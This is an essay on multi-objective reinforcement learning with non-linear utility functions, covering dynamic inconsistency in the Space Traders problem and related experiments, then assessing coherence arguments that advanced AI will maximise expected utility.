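According to *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), many recent algorithms still optimise a weighted sum at their core, including some that their designers present as population-based search or constrained optimisation. An agent trained this way has no reason to abandon its plan if all the objectives share one discount factor. The evidence on dynamic inconsistency comes from a smaller group of experiments in which the utility function u is non-linear.

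### The Space Traders problem

*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) describes a two-step problem called Space Traders. A ship must deliver a shipment from planet A to planet B, then return with the payment. On each leg the agent chooses among a direct route past space pirates, a longer indirect route that avoids them, and an unreliable teleporter. Any failure ends the mission.

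| Leg | Route | Chance of success | Time if it succeeds | Time if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Indirect | 100% | 12 | – |
| A to B | Direct | 90% | 6 | 1 |
| A to B | Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | Indirect | 100% | 10 | – |
| B to A | Direct | 90% | 8 | 7 |
| B to A | Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |

The first objective pays 1 if the ship gets home with the payment, and the second is the time taken, counted as a negative number. The agent wants the shortest average time among plans with at least an 88% chance of success. This goal concerns expected totals, since a single mission either succeeds or fails and only a policy can have a success rate of 88%. There are nine deterministic plans:

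| Route out | Route back | Expected total | Meets the 88% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | (1, −22) | Yes |
| Indirect | Direct | (0.9, −19.9) | Yes |
| Direct | Indirect | (0.9, −14.5) | Yes |
| Indirect | Teleport | (0.85, −12) | No |
| Teleport | Indirect | (0.85, −8.5) | No |
| Direct | Direct | (0.81, −12.61) | No |
| Direct | Teleport | (0.765, −5.5) | No |
| Teleport | Direct | (0.765, −6.715) | No |
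| Teleport | Teleport | (0.7225, 0) | No |

The best plan is to go out by the direct route and come back by the indirect one. The outward leg takes 5.5 units of time on average. The return leg takes 10 units, but only 90% of missions reach it, so the whole plan takes 14.5 units on average.

No weighted sum selects this plan, because another plan always scores higher. Teleporting out and returning indirectly scores higher if a successful mission is worth less than 120 units of time, and taking the indirect route both ways does if it is worth more than 75.

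### A change of mind at planet B

Suppose the agent sets out on the best plan and reaches planet B. If it evaluates its options afresh there, it ignores the risk it took from pirates on the way out. The direct route home has a 90% chance of success and takes 7.9 units on average, while the indirect route is certain to succeed and takes 10. Both clear the 88% threshold, so the faster direct route looks better. But an agent that takes the direct route both ways succeeds in only 81% of missions.

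Vamplew and colleagues present this as a fault in learning algorithms and don't relate it to the philosophical debate about dynamic choice. The three ways of choosing nevertheless fit the example well:

| Way of choosing | What the agent does | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to return indirectly, then switches to the direct route at planet B | (0.81, −12.61) |
| Sophisticated | Predicts that it would return directly, so goes out indirectly | (0.9, −19.9) |
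| Resolute | Goes out directly and returns indirectly, as planned | (0.9, −14.5) |

The naive agent misses the threshold, while the sophisticated agent meets it by going out indirectly, which is the only way to keep the success rate above 88% if it is going to return directly. But the sophisticated agent's missions take 5.4 units longer on average than the resolute agent's and succeed no more often. Its shortest possible mission lasts 19 units, while the resolute agent's longest lasts 16.

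The sophisticated agent's plan is Pareto-dominated by one that was available from the start. This isn't a money pump, because nobody offers the agent any trades. The agent also isn't worse off in every case, since it may sometimes get home when pirates would have caught the resolute agent on the way out.

Machina's rule, under which an agent counts the risks it has already borne, gives the same answer as resolute choice. At planet B, the agent averages the outcomes of each route home with those of the 10% of missions that failed on the way out. The indirect route then scores (0.9, −14.5) and the direct route (0.81, −12.61), so only the indirect route meets the threshold.

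An augmented state doesn't provide this information. When the agent is at planet B, it has earned nothing on the success objective, whichever route it took. The state also records the time the agent has spent getting there, but not the missions that never reached it.

A fresh evaluation can also make an agent too cautious. Vamplew and colleagues take an example from earlier work on probabilistic planning, in which an agent wants to minimise its average cost while succeeding at least 60% of the time. Its first action costs 1 and leads to one of two situations:

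- With probability 0.2, it chooses between a plan that costs 50 and always succeeds and a plan that costs 10 and succeeds half the time.
- With probability 0.8, it chooses between a plan that costs 30 and succeeds 75% of the time and a plan that costs nothing and always fails.

The best policy takes the plan that costs 10 in the unlikely situation and the plan that costs 30 in the likely one. It succeeds 70% of the time at an average cost of 27. But an agent that applies the 60% threshold in the unlikely situation will reject the plan that costs 10, because it has only a 50% chance of success, and take one that costs 50. That raises the average cost of its policy to 35 and gives it a success rate of 80%, which is higher than it needed.

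Applying u to realised totals would prevent such reversals, but it would also change the goal. In Space Traders, the agent would try to make every mission succeed, so it would take the indirect route both ways and spend 22 units of time. This would be a poor policy for a company that makes many deliveries and accepts a few failures.

Randomising can improve on the best deterministic plan. If the agent teleports out and returns indirectly in 65% of missions, and takes the indirect route both ways in the rest, its expected total is (0.9025, −13.225). This plan needs commitment even before departure, because an agent that draws the teleporter has an 85% chance of success, which is below its threshold, and would want to draw again.

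### Q-learning on Space Traders

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that stores an estimate of the total future reward for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken slightly towards the reward received plus the estimate for the action the agent would choose next. In the multiobjective version, the estimates are vectors, and the agent applies the utility function u to them to choose an action.

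The estimates for the outward routes are therefore based on what the agent would choose at planet B. A sophisticated agent reasons the same way, so Q-learning should arrive at the sophisticated plan of going out indirectly and returning directly.

Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, tested this with 20 training runs of 20,000 missions each. They considered only deterministic stationary policies, because some applications require them. Their standard algorithm also records the expected reward collected so far. It ended on the sophisticated plan in 13 runs, the best plan in one, the indirect route both ways in four, and a plan that misses the threshold in two.

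Some of this variation came from noise. With a constant learning rate, the estimates never settle, because each new mission moves them by the same fraction. When Ding and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, all 20 runs ended on the sophisticated plan, so the single success had been due to chance.

They then tried several remedies, with these results:

| Method | Runs that found the best plan, constant learning rate | With a decaying learning rate |
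|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Redesigned rewards | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Redesigned rewards, with an extra state on the direct route | 0 of 20 | – |
| Q-learning with statistics about other missions | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| The same, with the time costs of the two legs swapped | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Choosing a whole plan at the start | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The redesigned rewards penalise failure by 1 on the success objective, which moves the equivalent threshold to 0.76. An agent that goes out directly now arrives at planet B with an accumulated expected reward of −0.1, which reflects the one-in-ten risk of failure it has already taken. Returning directly adds 0.8, for a total of 0.7, which is below the threshold. Returning indirectly adds 1, for a total of 0.9, which is above it.

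This depends on the layout of the problem. When Ding and colleagues added a state partway along the direct route, the record at planet B no longer included the penalty, and no run found the best plan. A designer using this method would have to find a reward that happened to carry the right information in each new environment.

The next method, which they call MOSS, gathers the missing information directly. For each state, it estimates the share p of missions that reach it, the average reward **c** collected by then, and the average total **E** of missions that never reach it. If **Q**(a) is the expected future reward from action a, the agent applies u to

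$$\mathbf{U}(a)=p\,(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{Q}(a))+(1-p)\,\mathbf{E}$$

This has the same form as Machina's rule, with estimates in place of known probabilities and totals.

MOSS solved the original problem but failed when Ding and colleagues swapped the travel times of the two legs. The best plan was then to go out indirectly and return directly, at (0.9, −15.5), but MOSS still chose to go out directly and return indirectly, at (0.9, −18.7). This happened because its statistics covered all missions, including those in which the agent explored other routes. Some of those missions failed before planet B, so the agent's risk estimate included failures that its actual plan would avoid. If exploration causes more than about 2% of missions to fail on the way out, returning directly seems to miss the threshold. A version that gathered statistics in a separate phase, using only the agent's current plan,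 didn't solve the problem either.

The swapped version shows that counting other branches can do harm if the agent counts the wrong ones. Ordinary sophisticated reasoning leads the agent to return directly, which is the best plan in that version.

The last method removes the choice at planet B. The agent picks one of the nine plans at the start of each mission, carries it out, and learns only how good each plan is as a whole. This enforces resolute choice, and with a decaying learning rate the agent found the best plan every time. However, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of states, reaching about 3.5 billion with three actions and 20 states, so the method is useful mainly for identifying the source of the problem.

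Ding and colleagues also discuss K-learning, an algorithm Vincent proposed in 2024 that usually finds the best plan on problems of this kind. Its estimates depend on the agent's whole path instead of its current state, so its simplest form needs memory that also grows exponentially.

### Failures caused by noise

Comparing standard Q-learning with the whole-plan method separates the two causes of failure, which are noise and making a new choice at planet B. With a decaying learning rate, standard Q-learning has little noise but still always picks the wrong plan, so its failures come from the new choice. The whole-plan method never makes a new choice, so its six failures with a constant learning rate must come from noise.

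Noise matters so much here because the best plan exceeds the threshold by only two percentage points. With the learning rate of 0.01 that Ding and colleagues used, an estimate of a 90% success rate is typically off by about two points. In one run, several lucky missions in a row raised the estimated success rate of taking the direct route both ways above 88%, and for a while the agent treated that plan as the best.

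An agent with a linear u is less vulnerable to such errors. A small estimation error can make it pick the wrong action only if the two actions are nearly equal in value, so it loses little value. If u has a threshold, the agent can lose a lot from a small error. Suppose two actions are worth (10,5) and (8.5,6), and the agent's score is the second amount, minus 100 if the first is below 8.8. It should take (10,5), which scores 5. If it overestimates the 8.5 by half a unit, it will take (8.5,6), which scores −94.

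*Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) identifies a related problem called value function interference. An action may lead to different reward vectors each time it is taken, and the algorithm stores their average. If the vectors are (4,0) and (0,4), equally often, the average is (2,2). An agent that maximises the minimum of its realised totals will then value the action at 2, although the minimum is 0 every time. Noise can cause this even in a deterministic environment, because if the agent keeps switching between two later actions, the algorithm averages their results.

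These agents are wrong about the outcomes of their actions, and better estimates would correct their beliefs. An agent that changes its mind at planet B already estimates each route home correctly, so better estimates don't help it.

### Fair agents that use their records

Experiments on fairness have mostly tested whether an agent needs memory, rather than whether it is dynamically consistent. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) treat each objective as the interests of one user and maximise the expected geometric mean of the users' realised totals. Such an agent is dynamically consistent if it keeps a record of each user's total so far, so any failure without that record is due to the lack of memory.

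They show how large that failure can be by extending Vamplew and Foale's two-step problem, in which an agent balances two rewards, to n users. One user, chosen at random, receives a unit of reward. The agent then gives a unit to every user except one of its choice. If it remembers who received the first unit, it leaves that user out, and everyone ends up with 1, for a geometric mean of 1. A stationary policy can only guess whom to leave out, and a wrong guess leaves one user with nothing and a geometric mean of 0. Its expected score is therefore 1/n, which with ten users is a tenth of the best possible score.

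Finding the best policy with memory is hard, even in a deterministic environment. Fan and colleagues show this with an agent that hands out indivisible items one at a time, so that the best policy is the one that divides the items most fairly. No efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the fairest division unless P = NP. By contrast, an efficient algorithm can find a randomised policy that maximises the geometric mean of expected totals. The criterion under which an agent never has a reason to abandon its plan can therefore be harder to optimise.

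Welfare Q-Learning only partly accounts for the rewards an agent has already received. When the agent acts, it adds its discounted record of past rewards to the estimated future reward and picks the action whose total has the highest geometric mean across objectives. But the estimates are computed as if the agent will ignore this record from the next step on, when in fact it will keep using it. The estimates converge, although the resulting policy may not be optimal.

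Fan and colleagues tested the algorithm in two simulated worlds, averaging the results over 50 runs. In the first, a taxi serves several pairs of pick-up and drop-off points, and each pair counts as a user. The algorithm achieved the highest geometric mean of any method they tried. An agent that used the same learned estimates but ignored its record when acting did worse on both the geometric mean and the average number of deliveries. The record lets the taxi make several trips for the same user before switching, when it would otherwise have to drive one long loop to serve everybody.

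In the taxi world, weighted sums scored lowest on the geometric mean because even the best weights left some users unserved. Rotating between policies that each serve one user did almost as well as Welfare Q-Learning when the agent switched every 227 steps, the best interval found by a search. Rotation did less well in the second world, where an agent gathers gold, gems and swords that appear at random, because an agent that concentrates on one resource passes by others nearby.

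The second world also shows how sensitive an agent with fixed weights can be to the scale of the rewards. The weighted-sum agent neglected swords at first, but when Fan and colleagues raised the reward for a sword to 50, it gathered swords and neglected gems. The agent that used the geometric mean, which doesn't require rewards to share a common unit, collected a similar mixture in both cases.

### Scheduling toxic work

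Mertens and colleagues trained agents on their problem of assigning three workers to three toxic tasks for 30 days, applying u at different points. They scored each worker's exposure on an S-shaped curve that falls most steeply at 25 units for a single day and at 400 units for a month, and added the three scores. The agents learned different schedules:

| Where the agent applies u | Schedule it learned |
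|---|---|
| To each day's exposure | Workers mostly stay on the task that suits their skill |
| To each month's realised total | Workers rotate, and all three end up near 400 units |
| To the expected monthly total | The two more skilled workers rotate and stay below 400, while the least skilled takes far more |
| To all three, multiplied together | The least skilled worker does the most toxic task even more often |

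The daily and monthly limits favor different schedules. If the most skilled worker does the most toxic task every day, no single dose exceeds the daily limit, but the doses add up to about 525 units over the month. The rotating schedule keeps the monthly totals down, but its daily doses sometimes exceed the limit.

The contrast between realised and expected totals is less reliable because Mertens and colleagues used a different learning algorithm for each criterion. By their formula, three workers with 400 units each score 0.5, for a total of 1.5. Keeping the least skilled worker on the most toxic task and the others on the lighter ones scores close to 2. Exposure varies too little from month to month to change these totals much, so an agent that scores realised totals should also have kept the least skilled worker on the most toxic task. Its gentler schedule may be due more to incomplete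 learning than to its criterion.

Mertens and colleagues used only three random seeds and call the study an illustrative proof of concept. Their agents never had a chance to reconsider a plan, so the study doesn't test for preference reversal. It suggests that the shape of u can matter as much as where the agent applies it. An S-shaped u, unlike a concave one, makes it worthwhile to give up on one worker who is already far above the limit.

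### Optimising a whole policy at once

Several algorithms published in 2026 handle a concave u, one that favours balanced totals, by adjusting the whole policy instead of comparing actions state by state. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, maximise u of the expected totals as measured from the start of a run. Write J₁, J₂ and so on for these totals and θ for the policy's adjustable parameters. The direction of steepest improvement is

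$$\nabla_\theta\,u(\mathbf{J})=\sum_i \frac{\partial u}{\partial J_i}\,\nabla_\theta J_i$$

Each update therefore improves a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights that depend on how well the current policy does on each. If u is the sum of logarithms and the expected totals are (8,2), the weights are ⅛ and ½, so a unit of the second objective counts four times as much as a unit of the first. The weights become more equal as the expected totals do.

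Noise is a problem here too, because the algorithm estimates the totals from a sample of runs. Suppose an expected total is really 2, but samples give 1 or 3 with equal probability. The correct weight is ½, but the weights computed from the samples are 1 and ⅓, which average ⅔. Larger samples reduce this bias, but with earlier methods, cutting the final error to a tenth required about 10,000 times as much data. Ganesh and Aggarwal prove that a better estimator needs only about 100 times as much, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and that the simple estimator does equally well if u is smooth enough.

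*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) rejects standard value-based methods for concave-utility problems, because the objective cannot be written as a sum of fixed rewards and the best policy may have to randomise. Its algorithm recomputes the rewards from the current policy. The guarantee applies to a mixture of the policies produced during training, meaning that the agent picks one at random and follows it.

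An agent trained by one of these methods behaves as if it were resolute. Its weights stop changing when training ends, and it then acts on its policy without calculating u again. Kim and colleagues give a clear example of the resulting behaviour with a taxi that serves two groups of passengers. They compared policies over 100 runs:

- The policy trained on realised totals served both groups in every run.
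- The policy trained on expected totals served only one group in each run, and achieved balance by favouring different groups in different runs.

In one situation, the taxi had already served the first group three times. The policy trained on realised totals switched to the second group, while the policy trained on expected totals continued with the first. The expected-totals policy would also have switched if it had applied u to that run alone, because the sum of logarithms is unboundedly low when a group has no deliveries. It continued because other runs would serve the second group.

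The agent keeps to its plan because it has no means of reconsidering it, not because it has resolved to do so in McClennen's sense. A designer could add such a means by accident. Resuming training on Space Traders with missions that begin at planet B would teach the agent to return by the direct route, and adding a planner that applied u afresh at every step would have the same effect. An agent that follows a mixture of policies also has to draw its policy only once per run, since drawing again at every step could produce different totals.

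Some designers build in sophisticated choice instead. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) follows Strotz in treating the agent's present and future selves as players in a game, and trains the agent to find a plan that none of them wants to leave. The method is meant for problems where the objective is a non-linear function of expectations, such as choosing investments by the mean and variance of their returns. In Space Traders, it would lead to the slower plan of going out indirectly and returning directly. The agent would lose 5.4 units of time per mission, but it would still want to follow its plan if it reconsidered at planet B.

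## What follows for arguments that advanced AI will maximise expected utility

An agent that abandons its own plans wastes something it cares about, and its trainers would usually prefer that it didn't. Some writers on AI safety have concluded from this that we can predict something about advanced AI without knowing how it will be built. They make what is called the coherence argument, reasoning that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can be exploited, and that highly capable agents will avoid being exploitable and will therefore maximise expected utility.

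### The premises, and where non-linear agents fit

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicted that AI systems would strive to act approximately like the rational agents of economics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, later developed the idea. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, breaks the argument into three premises:

- Exploitability: for each of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a series of trades can lead any agent that violates it to a guaranteed loss.
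- Avoidance: advanced AI won't be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that an AI behaves as if it maximises expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

The conclusion follows from the exploitability and avoidance premises, but it is useful only if the informativeness premise is also true. The conclusion is only about behaviour, so it can hold even if the AI never calculates expected utilities.

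Agents with a non-linear u affect the argument differently depending on how they use u. The table assumes that u is strictly increasing and that the agent knows what offers are coming.

| How the agent uses its non-linear u | Maximises expected utility over totals? | Exploitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies it to realised totals and keeps a record | Yes | No |
| Applies it to expected totals and re-evaluates at every choice | No | Yes |
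| Applies it to expected totals and keeps to its plan | No | No |

An agent that scores realised totals is already an expected-utility maximiser. So even if the coherence argument succeeds, it gives no reason to expect that advanced AI will add up its objectives with fixed weights. The agent that keeps to its plan violates independence, but no trader can exploit it, so it is a counterexample to the exploitability premise. The agent that re-evaluates is exploitable, so in its case the argument depends on whether training and competition would change it.

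### Whether a theorem supports the exploitability premise

Defenders of the argument often cite "coherence theorems". Elliott Thornley replies that, without further assumptions, no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses.

Defenders of the coherence argument could add the missing assumptions, but they would then have to show that advanced AI will satisfy them. For independence, the main assumption is separability. Gustafsson defends it as a requirement of rationality, but the coherence argument requires the prediction that advanced AI will satisfy it, and an AI could be very capable without doing so. *AI prediction case study 5* similarly argues, about Omohundro's version, that even if an agent that violates the axioms will predictably lose assets, it doesn't directly follow that the agent will be driven to become an expected-utility maximiser.

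Bales thinks the exploitability premise fails for continuity. An agent that violates continuity, like one that gives one objective strict priority over another, may pay a fixed price for a tiny improvement in its chances, but it isn't certain to lose.

An AI that gives one objective strict priority over another could be hard to exploit, even though no numerical utility function represents its preferences. Suppose a stranger promises it an infinitely valuable outcome in return for £100. The AI should ask whether the stranger is lying, and whether some other use of the £100 has a better chance of producing infinite value.

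Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) makes an argument that applies directly to agents with several objectives. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. Yudkowsky concludes that if no set of exchange rates can explain a person's trades, they could have traded differently and ended up with strictly more. Similarly, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many patients of every kind as possible must behave as if one kind of patient is worth a consistent number of another.

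This looks like an argument for fixed weights, but it requires consistent rates only among choices that contribute to the same total. Suppose an administrator runs two hospitals, each with a budget of 12 that can't be moved. At the first hospital, it costs 1 to save a heart patient and 1 to save a kidney patient. At the second, it costs 1 to save a heart patient and 3 to save a kidney patient. The administrator wants to maximise whichever number is smaller, heart patients saved or kidney patients saved:

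| Where the administrator applies the minimum | First hospital (heart, kidney) | Second hospital (heart, kidney) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| To each hospital separately | (6,6) | (3,3) | (9,9) |
| To the combined total | (0,12) | (12,0) | (12,12) |

Applying the minimum to the combined total, instead of to each hospital separately, saves six more people and avoids any waste, even though the preferences are just as non-linear.

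Maximising a weighted sum that counts each kidney patient as two heart patients also gives (12,12). But if the cost of saving a kidney patient at the first hospital rises to 3, the administrator who maximises the smaller number saves six of each. An administrator who maximises the weighted sum with the old weights would save 24 heart patients and no kidney patients. Neither result is wasteful, so we can't use Yudkowsky's argument to predict which administrator an advanced AI would resemble.

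### Utility functions over histories

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah applies the emptiness objection to AI. Even a robot that lies on the ground twitching maximises some utility function over histories, so we cannot infer anything about what an AI will do from the fact that it maximises expected utility.

Bales agrees, and thinks the argument needs some restriction on the utility functions an AI might have. We might get one by studying current training methods, or by assuming that an AI's utility function will be fairly simple. But knowing that much about an AI's goals may be more useful than knowing that it maximises expected utility.

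Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives two replies to Shah. One is that a pressure towards coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. The other is that an agent's behaviour can look coherent when the agent isn't. For example, two couples might each be sitting in a parked car, one happy to stay there and the other stuck because one partner wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea. Both cars stay parked, but only the second couple has a reason to change what they are doing.

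Grace also describes an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, then takes a 1-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays more than at the start and can't go to the classes. Some utility function over histories ranks this sequence first. But if the assistant wants only a good membership and a low price, it has a reason to change.

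Grace expects such an agent to become a less conflicted version of itself. For example, an agent that treats a red ball as worth anywhere between 10 and 15 blue balls is more likely to settle on a rate of 12 than to start valuing one peculiar sequence of trades. If this is right, an agent that keeps paying for coin tosses because it cares most about its worst-off objective would probably stop paying but keep caring about that objective.

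### Whether training removes sure losses

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defends these arguments better than any theorem does. It argues that an AI and its designers don't need to care about the axioms, as long as they notice particular losses. Someone with Allais preferences might pay a cent to switch from one gamble to another and, after the first roll of the dice, pay another cent to switch back. An agent that can learn from experience, or a programmer who reads its accounts, will see the two wasted cents and try to prevent further losses of this kind.

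Yudkowsky claims that people won't be able to predict any large inconsistency in an advanced AI. An inconsistency simple enough for us to predict and harmful enough to matter should also be easy for the AI to find and remove. He allows for exceptions, such as harmless inconsistencies and training methods that overlook a particular kind of mistake. He doesn't expect perfect coherence, which would take too much computation.

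Q-learning on Space Traders is a small example of such a training method. In Ding and colleagues' runs with a decaying learning rate, it always settled on a needlessly slow plan, even though there were only nine plans, few enough to compare by hand. More training of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the algorithm ignored missions that failed on the outbound trip. A more capable agent might notice and correct the problem, but we can't assume that every training method will correct it.

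Bales doubts the avoidance premise for broader reasons. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. This suggests that being exploitable does them little harm, or that the benefits of voting outweigh the harm. However, boards also keep minutes and can refuse to reopen a decision, so they may survive because they can commit to their decisions rather than because circular preferences are harmless.

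Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. One possible explanation is that more intelligent agents have more detailed preferences, which are harder to keep consistent.

Full immunity to exploitation also has drawbacks. Teaching an AI about financial markets might protect its money better than spending the same effort on making its preferences consistent. Maximising expected utility is also computationally intractable if the agent distinguishes enough possible states of the world. Bales concludes that training will probably push AI towards maximising expected utility without taking it all the way, and that the push will be strongest in situations that are common or carry a serious risk of exploitation.

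The pressure on an AI to become coherent also depends on its surroundings. According to *Agency and Coherence*, a system trained alone by gradient descent is under less of this pressure than one surrounded by scheming, coherent rivals, although even weak pressure adds up with enough training.

### When someone could actually exploit the agent

As Bales points out, an agent gains nothing from being immune to exploitation that never happens. To exploit an agent that scores expected totals, a trader has to know its utility function and be able to supply what it wants. If the agent's exploitable preferences concern a rare mineral, for instance, only someone with access to the mineral can take advantage of them. The trader also has to make at least two well-timed offers, and the agent must re-evaluate its options after chance events instead of keeping to its earlier plan.

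*On Money-Pump Arguments* adds that the trader needs to know what the agent regards as an outcome. Someone who pays to travel from one city to another, and then pays to travel back, may look like the victim of a money pump. But if they wanted the journey, they got what they paid for. Another question in the essay is how much more capable than the agent the trader is allowed to be. If the trader can plan ahead and the agent can't, the agent's losses may reflect its reasoning more than its preferences.

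Some of these conditions may be easier to meet with software than with people. Bales mentions that an adversary might get hold of an AI's source code. A trader could try out offers on one copy of an AI before using them on another. A system that starts each session with no record of earlier ones can't keep to a plan it made in them.

A trader who wants to take advantage of an AI has simpler methods than exploiting its dynamic inconsistency. Bales notes that people mostly exploit one another through fraud, threats, economic power or better information, and all of these work on expected-utility maximisers too.

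Training may do little to protect an agent from traders if it rarely meets them during training. Suppose an agent that scores expected totals by their minimum tosses a coin for (4,0) or (0,4), and that in one toss out of 1,000 a trader offers it nine new tosses, each for a fee of 0.5 on each objective. A naive agent then loses 4.5 on each objective, but its average loss is only 0.0045 per toss, compared with an expected total of 2. Such a small loss would have little effect on training, but a trader who discovered the weakness afterwards would exploit it repeatedly.

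Losses can also occur without a trader. Bales observes that ordinary events may present an agent with the same sequence of choices, as happens to the naive agent in Space Traders. That agent abandons its plan on every mission that reaches planet B, so training has much more to correct.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists further conditions that an agent must meet before the possibility of loss would lead it to change its own preferences:

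- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for it to make the problem a priority.
- It treats the loss as a reason to become coherent.
- It is able to change its preferences.

An agent might fail the third condition by reasoning that because each trade was good, the total loss must have been worth it. The agent that pays for coin tosses could easily make this mistake, because each fee looks worthwhile at the time. To notice the waste, it has to compare the whole sequence of trades with refusing every offer.

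### Many small gambles

Another defence of expected utility doesn't involve exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes arguments based on axioms from arguments about what happens statistically in the long run. Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, uses a long-run argument to recover much of expected utility theory for agents that reject independence.

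Armstrong considers an agent that must accept or refuse n independent gambles, whose returns are single numbers that add up. Each gamble has an average return of β > 0 and a standard deviation of at most K. The agent isn't risk-loving, and it values a gamble at close to its average return if the spread is narrow enough relative to that average.

If the agent accepts every gamble, its total return has an average of nβ and a standard deviation of at most K√n. The ratio of spread to average is then

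$$\frac{K\sqrt{n}}{n\beta}=\frac{K}{\beta\sqrt{n}}$$

This halves whenever n quadruples. With enough gambles, accepting them all is worth nearly as much to the agent as receiving nβ for certain. Refusing more than a small fraction would lower the average by more than the agent could gain from reduced risk, so it accepts almost all of them and behaves much like an agent that cares only about average returns.

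*On The Independence Axiom* accepts the proof but argues that it doesn't apply when gains and losses compound, because long-run growth then depends on the average logarithm of the growth factors. The proof also requires the gambles to be independent, since their results would not even out if a single coin toss decided all of them.

The result only partly extends to vectors. If each gamble has an average return that is clearly positive on every objective, the same reasoning works for the minimum of the totals, because refusing many gambles would lower every expected total. But many gambles help one objective and harm another. Suppose an agent starts with nothing and can accept any number of 1,000 gambles with an average return of (3,−1). It would accept them all if it maximised a weighted sum with weights of ½ and ½, but refuse them all if it maximised the minimum, because the second total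 would become negative.

Suppose half of the gambles have an average return of (3,−1) and the other half (−1,3). An agent that maximises the minimum of its totals will accept them all and end up with about (1000,1000), even though it would refuse any one of them if offered alone. Repetition reduces the agent's concern about risk but not its concern about balance.

It also makes two of the non-linear criteria agree. If an agent tosses a coin n times for (4,0) or (0,4) and applies the minimum to its grand total, its average scores are as follows:

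| Number of tosses | Score per toss, realised totals | Score per toss, expected totals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.51 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1.98 | 2 |

If the alternative is a sure (1,1) each time, the agent that scores realised totals prefers the sure option when there is only one toss, but prefers tossing when there are at least four. This agent maximises expected utility over its grand total, but an observer who saw only its individual choices might think it violated independence, because it keeps choosing the toss while appearing to care about the smaller amount.

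Repetition may also protect an agent that scores expected totals and keeps re-evaluating, depending on the shape of u. If such an agent faces 1,000 tosses and the first gives it (4,0), its expected grand total is then (2002,1998). If it gives up 0.5 on each objective to replace that result with a new toss, the expected total becomes (1999.5,1999.5).

With the minimum, paying raises the score from 1998 to 1999.5, so the agent pays, as it would if there were only one toss. With the geometric mean, paying lowers the score from about 1999.999 to 1999.5, so the agent refuses; it would pay at most about 0.001. The geometric mean is smooth, so it is almost linear over small changes, and a trader can take very little from the agent. The minimum has a sharp corner where the two totals are equal, and an agent that seeks balance will often be near that corner.

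### Linear weights, memory or commitment

*Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, a forum post discussed at length in early 2025, suggests that expected-utility maximisers may be only one of several stable forms of mind. Each form could reinforce itself for a time. For example, people or language models that believe a rational mind maximises expected utility may try to act that way and get better at it. The post tentatively offers an economy as an example of another form, since an economy can grow more powerful without a fixed utility function.

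Some commenters think this underrates the coherence argument. One says the real test is whether anyone can exploit the agent, and that an agent can pass this test without an explicit utility function. Others agree that exploitation creates some pressure but think other pressures may be stronger. For instance, an agent may need to keep its own parts working together, or to become one that others want to cooperate with. These pressures could favour fairness between objectives, or a reputation for keeping to plans.

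An AI might also choose how to change itself, or what kind of successor to build. Bales points out that the AI would judge these options by its current preferences. If those preferences were circular, making the successor's preferences transitive would mean removing or reversing one of them. The successor might then pay for something that the original AI considered worse.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that scores expected totals by their minimum. Suppose it wants a successor that no trader can pump, and considers three designs. The table shows how the original agent would score each successor's behaviour in three situations:

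| Successor | Free toss, then offers of new tosses for a fee | Free toss, then an offer to swap (4,0) for (1,1) after heads | Choice between (4,4) and (10,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same u, but keeps to its plan | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Weighted sum, weights ½ and ½ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Minimum of realised totals, with memory | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |

None of these successors pays for new tosses. But the one that maximises a weighted sum takes (10,0), and the one that scores realised totals accepts the swap after heads. By the original agent's standards, the successor that keeps to its plan is the best, because it makes the plan the original agent would have made and carries it out.

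This is a reason to expect self-modifying agents to favour commitment, provided they can foresee the relevant choices and record their plans. It doesn't apply to an agent that already scores realised totals, which needs only its memory. And if memory and planning take a lot of resources, fixed weights might be the better option because they take few.

Designers may also choose fixed weights for reasons unrelated to exploitation. One commenter on the forum post notes that optimisation methods have mostly handled a single number for about a century, so engineers got used to adding up their objectives. A vase designer who does this has to decide how much extra weight and cost to accept for more strength before seeing which combinations are possible. The commenter thinks designers often learn what they want only by comparing several good vases. If advanced AI turns out to have linear preferences,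 the reason may be the convenience of weighted sums rather than pressure from traders.

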